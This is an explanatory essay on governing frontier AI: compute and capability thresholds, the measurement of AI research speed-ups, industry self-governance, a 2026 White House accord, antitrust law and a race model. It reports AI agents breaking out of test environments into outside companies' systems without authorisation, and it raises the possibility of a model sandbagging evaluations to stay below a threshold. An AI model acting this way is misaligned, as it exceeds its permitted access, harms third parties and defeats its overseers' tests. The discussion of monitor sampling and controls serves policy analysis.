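A one-way power prevents an agency from extending its reach to small companies without a vote in Congress, and it gives investors a fixed rule to plan around. But an agency could protect small companies just as well by designating individual models below the threshold. Thomas wants case-by-case designation for newcomers that have clearly organized their business to evade the rules. The EU's act goes further by letting the European Commission move the threshold in either direction and designate less compute-intensive models with equivalent capabilities.

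### What a compute line leaves out

A dangerous model can fall below even a well-chosen training threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to reach frontier capability without crossing such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs.

Lawmakers have partly dealt with later training. California's act and the FRONTIER Act both count a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes, toward the model's total computation. If the developer of the smaller model added 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the company would become a frontier developer, perhaps months after it released the model. The House bill is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's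 model. If the original training counts, a start-up could become a frontier developer by doing a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the start-up could change a powerful model considerably and have no duties of its own.

A bigger gap is that none of these thresholds counts the compute used when a model runs. A model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. *Beyond Training* describes a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can do much more work on each question. A model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below the European threshold as well.

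Adding this compute to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would match its training compute after processing 90 trillion tokens. Millions of people asking it for recipes could use that many tokens, and so could one team designing a virus. The danger depends much more on how much compute a user can put into a single task, which a yearly total doesn't show.

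Developers can put more compute into a task than anyone else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times more compute than the public does. A training threshold covers unreleased models, because the training run is the trigger, but it applies equally to a stored, unused model and one running thousands of experiments to build its successor. A rule for internal deployment therefore needs a second trigger, such as giving the model permission to launch training runs.

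### From a test result to a safeguard

Under a capability threshold, a developer names an ability that would make its model dangerous, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic's policy has worked this way since 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic worried that a model might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make a biological weapon, so it set a threshold for this capability and tested what its models knew. The models eventually passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run. This didn't prove that they could help anyone build a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It decided to act as if the models had crossed the threshold, and in May 2025 it activated a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3.

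The package required tighter security for the model's weights and better protection against misuse. Anthropic built classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In plans from October 2024, listed on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), classifiers were one of four layers of protection. The others were restrictions on who could use the model for what, slower monitoring for anything the classifiers missed, and a procedure for responding when someone found a way around them.

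According to the same page, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it activated the safeguards that same month. A threshold is a much weaker commitment if whoever sets it can change the consequences of crossing it as a model gets close. A legislature can also change its rules, but it has to do so in public and usually more slowly.

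Anthropic found that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A statute could deal with this by applying the duty unless the developer can show that its model lacks the capability. Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily. The drawback is that some harmless models would carry expensive safeguards.

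Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

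A law that ties duties to a model's capability would have to specify which tasks measure that capability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, while models were weaker at those that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A threshold based on programming tasks would therefore take effect much earlier than one based on research judgment.

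Independent testing before release might not settle whether a legal duty applies to a model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. Its study wasn't meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and so keep its developer below a capability threshold. It can't lower the count of its training operations this way, and an inspector can check that count against chip use and electricity bills. A compute threshold is therefore worth keeping, even though it measures danger poorly. Without one, a company would have to run a full set of tests just to find out whether the law applied to its model. Thomas would start with 10^26 operations and have the supervising agency eventually replace the figure with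 a capability test. It would be safer to keep the compute threshold as a first filter and use capability tests to add duties above it and catch exceptions below it.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference matters because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run the experiment.

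Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the policy's other conditions for a doubling to count. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

METR investigated the pace from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

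METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

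METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An official who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have missed the acceleration. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

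Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from a government official who is required to keep it confidential.

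The redactions matter more because the measurements are so close to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the later assessment and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed".

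On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

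Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the speed-up Anthropic expects.

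The consequences are fairly mild for a threshold about losing control of AI development. Anthropic plans to record all its critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of its models' goals and behaviour, and risk reports open to outside review. The policy lets the company decide whether to pause. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to them alone.

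Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. If lawmakers tie legal duties to the speed of AI research, they will need a more routine way to get this evidence, because the company subject to the rule also holds nearly all the information about whether it applies.

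## Standards that companies write and check themselves

Most capability thresholds now in use are in documents that developers wrote for themselves. The companies have also set up industry bodies to agree on common methods, and in September 2026 six of the companies signed a joint pledge at the White House. These are all forms of self-governance, in which companies write, check and enforce their own rules without being legally required to.

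### Safety frameworks

A safety framework turns a general promise to be careful into instructions for staff. An engineer should be able to look up which tests a new model needs, how much protection its weights need if it does well on those tests, and who has to approve its release.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaving eight of the twenty without one. Writing a framework is the easiest part of self-governance because it doesn't yet require a company to give anything up.

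The company also decides what its framework requires. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Large developers can still make major changes to their frameworks, but California now requires them to explain each one within 30 days.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes two documents of this kind. The Preparedness Framework defines how the company manages the most serious risks, including its internal practices. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations, such as reporting on models and responding to incidents.

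A company's own staff do most of the checking, and outside testers take part when the company invites them. OpenAI has worked this way with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and credits their tests with concrete improvements to its systems. OpenAI wants testers to disclose which system they examined, which tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities and what resources they had. Those details can change the result, since a tester who allows a model one attempt without web access will probably find it less capable than one who allows a hundred attempts and a search engine.

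Auditors also need shared criteria, because without them two assessors could ask different questions about the same company and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria.

### The Forum and the planned Authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised safety research, technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support best practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

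The Forum is useful for this kind of exchange. If one company finds a way around a safeguard that its competitors also use, they all benefit from an early warning. But the Forum can't stop a model or make a member act on the warning.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a plan for a stronger body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

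The companies first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains why they went on without it. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections.

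The Authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not settled whether the Authority would also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but the group had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work. It was considering well-known people for the leadership, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and was considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list.

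Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The companies modelled it on FINRA, but FINRA can discipline brokers because the law makes them join, whereas a company expelled from the Authority could carry on training models.

Private certification can still put pressure on companies if others rely on it. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American testing company, has no general power to ban unsafe toasters, but many shops won't stock a toaster without a recognised safety mark. Banks and hospitals could similarly refuse to buy AI from a developer that lacked the Authority's approval. This pressure would work much better for products than for internal deployment, because a model used only inside the company has no customers who can refuse it.

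Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many makers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would create a new barrier to entry. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution without solving the problem.

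The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. As far as public reports showed, the Authority had not opened by early December 2026.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others train on. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

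The document that the White House called the Accord on Super Intelligence is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text fits on one page, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Under the commitment, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control.

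| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams running the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal checking team | Make sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended |
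| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure someone fixes any problems |

This is a standard way for a large company to manage risk, and it has advantages. An engineer who finds a fault doesn't have to rely on a manager to report it, because the internal team and the auditor can each report to the board directly. The agreement also covers training as well as release, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training.

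The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. Suppose a developer designs a monitor that checks one in every thousand of its agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, even if an agent could do serious damage in the other 999. The agreed wording does not require an audit of adequacy, which would assess how many actions the monitor needs to check.

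The audit reports go to the board committee, and the text does not require the company to publish them or send them to the government. A board committee can be a strong check if its members can overrule the chief executive, which depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him. In 2024, two years before the accord, OpenAI gave a board committee authority to delay releases. This did not prevent the break-ins of July 2026, which occurred during testing.

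Companies face no penalty for ignoring any part of the "Super Intelligence" safety accord. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that it names no auditors. The accord also has no public deadline, so nobody can say that a company is late.

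Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. In remarks quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. That argument doesn't fit well with the document he had just signed, which relies on outside auditors to do that. If an auditor hired by the company can understand the controls, so can an auditor who reports to a government.

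A broken promise could still have legal consequences. US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long enforced that law against companies that violated their own privacy policies. A company that advertised independent audits and never held any might face a similar case. But the commission would have to show that the company misled customers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult when the promise is as general as "robust internal controls". Duball also notes that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

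Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". But according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the job as done. The accord's text is compatible with both views, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

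### When competitors agree to slow down

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. On September 12, Amodei had called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis. If these companies agreed with each other on how much to slow down, they could break American antitrust law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges are strictest about agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, which they usually condemn without considering any justification. An AI slowdown can resemble an agreement to limit output. Suppose three companies that each release a better model every four months agree to release one every eight months instead. Their customers would wait twice as long for each improvement. A cartel with no concern for safety would want the same agreement, because its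 members would save on training and could charge high prices for their old models for longer.

The companies could argue that the delay was part of a genuine safety standard. A court might then weigh its good and bad effects, but safety may not count in the way the companies hope. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that judges should consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and that an industry can't excuse itself by arguing that competition is bad for the public. Neither the engineers' concern nor the AI companies' is absurd, but the Court believed that exceptions are up to Congress.

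Technical standards are legally safer because a common test can help customers compare products, but companies can also abuse them. Steel companies once packed a meeting of the association that writes the main US electrical code so that it would vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim stand. A frontier AI standards body could similarly shut out a smaller competitor by requiring a test that only a company with a huge data centre can afford.

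Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with the labs, so he also has an interest in who writes the rules, but that would not stop a court from hearing his complaint. Antitrust law relies heavily on lawsuits by competitors, who receive three times their losses if they win.

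The legal risk depends on what exactly the companies do together.

| Action | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share safety research and warnings | Usually lawful, if they keep prices and launch plans out of it |
| Companies adopt a common test | Courts weigh the effects, and a test that shuts out competitors is risky |
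| Companies agree to cap or delay new models | Possibly illegal whatever the motive |
| Companies jointly ask Congress to impose a cap | Protected as lobbying, even if the law would reduce competition |

The president's involvement would not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Court replied that officials' approval could not give the companies immunity that Congress had not granted. Companies do have legal routes to cooperation. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although this doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence. Congress could also write an exemption, or put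 the industry body under an agency that approves its rules.

All of the secure routes require the government to act. That weakens the case for self-governance as an alternative to public rules, at least for a slowdown. Companies can agree privately on how to test a model, but they need the state's help to make a binding agreement on how fast to build the next one.

### Promises and scores

The accord of 2026 had a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models before release, report publicly on the models' capabilities and protect unreleased weights. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both agreements.

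Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments down into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had carried them out. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and scores of zero for eleven of the sixteen companies.

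A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of security measures, so a company that scored zero may still have them. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, so the score probably understates how much they do. But the lack of public evidence is a serious weakness in the promise itself, because if outsiders can't distinguish a company that protects its weights well from one that does nothing, neither company gains much by keeping its word. The study recommends that companies that make public commitments also show how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify.

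The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies' safety practices with what outside experts think the companies should be doing. A panel of reviewers grades the companies using public information and survey answers from companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or worse. No company scored higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems smarter than people.

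The Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of questions is not neutral. A company could reasonably object that a low grade for lacking a plan is unfair because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, though this objection is weaker if the company is trying to build one.

Scores like these describe a company at one point in time, and its practices can later get worse. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team doing this research never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. The promise was unusually clear because it included a number, but OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was kept.

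When a commitment is voluntary, no judge can settle a dispute over whether a company broke it. Google and its critics, for example, disagreed over what counts as a "release." Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. It considered the early version experimental. Critics, including dozens of British politicians, thought Google had released the model by letting anyone use it, and that the report was therefore late.

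Anthropic was much more open when it changed its policy in February 2026. Since 2023 it had guaranteed that it would hold back a model, or stop training it, if the safeguards were not good enough for the model's abilities. It dropped that guarantee in the third version of the policy, but it explained the decision publicly and added regular risk reports, which gave outsiders more information about the danger.

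Anthropic's earlier guarantee mattered because it was the closest thing in self-governance to a power to stop a model. It set a condition in advance, which limited the discretion of whoever was running the company when that condition was met. Under the new policy, executives decide at the time, with the model already finished and competitors close behind.

In 2026 OpenAI also reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which it had created in 2023 to measure catastrophic risks from its models. Other groups may have taken over its work, but a separate team has a manager who can object when a launch date leaves too little time for tests. If the people who build a model also assess it, the objection has to come from someone whose own deadline would slip.

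### The break-ins of summer 2026

Three companies that signed the accord had disclosed that their models went outside their test environments. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Infosecurity Magazine reported on August 6 that Meta had disclosed an incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic had before it. On September 10, the magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed another. By the end of September, Mascellino counted four cases in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

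In all three companies' cases, the news came from the developer. This is a point in favour of self-governance, particularly for OpenAI, because California's law did not require it to report the break-in. The developers may not always have noticed first, however, since the owner of a system can also spot an intruder. The announcement dates don't show the length of the delay either. Measuring it would require knowing when the model got in, when someone at the company found out and when the company told the victim, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish any of these times.

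Some of the most important information came from a leak rather than from the company. On the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks. OpenAI's own announcement had told the public that its agents broke out, but not that staff had raised concerns beforehand.

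The accord's second layer, an internal team with the power to get problems fixed, is meant for situations like the one in the emails. If staff can take their concerns to the board without going through the executives who want the tests finished, the board might insist on better security. But the concerns would stay inside the company, and a board under the same commercial pressure might side with the executives.

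Courts may impose the penalties that companies' own rules lack. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs accuse it of breaking California's law on unauthorised access to computers, and argue that it is responsible even if its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that it might also face large and unpredictable legal claims. Such lawsuits follow the damage rather than prevent it, and they need a victim who knows what happened.

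### When companies held back

Companies have sometimes restrained themselves even when this put them at a disadvantage. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had access to similar models.

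OpenAI paused work on its frontier models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

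OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September is the best evidence that a frontier developer can stop when something goes wrong. It covered the company's strongest models and began without a court order or a new law. OpenAI also now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes probably matter more than the pause, because they will also apply to the next model.

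While the pause was still in force, OpenAI held its annual developer event on September 29 and launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, Basu reports, Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return as well.

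Both pauses lasted about two weeks or less, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if a problem took a year to fix. A short pause leaves some chips idle and delays a launch, but a company that paused for a year could lose its best researchers and its place at the frontier. No leading developer has yet accepted a loss of that size.

Public examples also mislead about how often companies hold back. A company has good reasons to announce a pause, and much less reason to announce that its executives refused one its staff had asked for. The leaked OpenAI emails showed the company going ahead despite warnings. Nobody outside the labs knows how many similar warnings there have been, or how many dangerous experiments cautious managers have quietly cancelled.

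## Whether competing companies can restrain themselves

Companies' record of keeping and breaking promises can't settle whether self-governance would work for superintelligence, because no company has yet faced a decision that large. Critics therefore focus mostly on incentives. They argue that even a company that kept every promise would be making decisions whose worst results fall on other people, while its competitors gained from its caution.

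### When other people bear the harm

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Delaying the release would remove the danger but cost the company $20 billion.

Expected cost to society: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Most the company can expect to lose: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Society would want the delay, because it costs $20 billion and avoids an expected loss of $100 billion. The shareholders would refuse it, because they would pay $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. The same disagreement arises over any delay that costs between $5 billion and $100 billion. It can arise even if everyone is careful and honest and the executives have estimated the risk perfectly.

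Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, think technology companies have behaved this way before. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they say losses of privacy and the spread of misinformation resulted from companies prioritizing "externalizing the risks and costs of their decisions onto society."

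Outsiders also benefit from new models, however. If an earlier release were worth $90 billion to patients, scientists and other users, the delay would cost society $110 billion in total, and releasing the model would be better. The argument therefore shows that what is good for the company is a poor guide to what is good for everyone, not that companies always release too early. The case for delay gets stronger as the possible disaster gets larger, because deaths are permanent, whereas most of the benefits would still arrive a few months later.

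Even if legislators made the company liable for the damage, its expected loss would still be only $5 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying at most $500 billion of a $10 trillion judgment. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects AI companies to discount catastrophic risk for this reason.

One remedy is to charge companies heavily for near misses, while they can still pay. Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of a near miss that harms almost nobody. The delay would be worthwhile for the company only if a court would award more than $75 billion for that near miss, which is hard to imagine. Thomas adds that someone would first have to define a near miss, and statutes or court decisions would adapt slowly as models changed.

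Compulsory insurance would work better in principle. An insurer that could pay the $10 trillion in the example would charge at least $100 billion, and the company could avoid that bill by delaying. But no insurer has that much money. Thomas reports that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers provides policies of only $500 million, which is one twenty-thousandth of the damage in the example and less than the cover on a single airliner.

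Insurers would also struggle to judge a new model. Thomas writes that cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risk, and did so mostly by requiring established measures such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates. Liability and insurance are much more useful for harm that a company can afford to pay for, such as the damage from the break-ins of July 2026.

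A company's $500 billion value already includes its reputation, because that value depends on the trust of customers and investors. The reputational loss that defenders of self-governance often cite is therefore not an additional incentive for restraint. A reputation shared by a whole industry is a more promising incentive. If one disaster would wipe out five companies worth $500 billion each, their combined expected loss is $25 billion, and together they should be willing to pay for the $20 billion delay.

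American nuclear power companies reasoned roughly like this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. But the Institute never had to restrain them alone, because a government regulator could also close a reactor. The regulator did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that reactor operators had slept on duty.

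Executives would also be among the victims of a large enough disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Anyone who believes that has a strong personal reason to be careful. But if executives expect a competitor to build the same system a few months later, their own restraint hardly changes the danger, and they lose the chance to build the system more safely themselves.

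### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

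A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that competitor. With e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it finds a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters in the race. Skill mostly decides the winner when µ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting corners when µ is small.

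The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally careful competitor does. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
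- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous. That costs ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, s is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s is 1/5 and the chance is 80%, even though every team wants to avoid a disaster.

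The paper also gives formulas for the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. With µ = 1, the chances are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

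In every case in the table, extra teams make the outcome worse and lower enmity makes it better. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams have full information, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so with e = 1 a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2.

However, extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With µ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

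Enmity is the part of the model that best fits today's companies. The political scientist Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that each leading executive has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company getting there first. An executive who believes this has an enmity close to 1, even if he likes his competitors personally. A company founded to be the responsible one can therefore make the race worse if its staff conclude that a win by anyone else would be a disaster.

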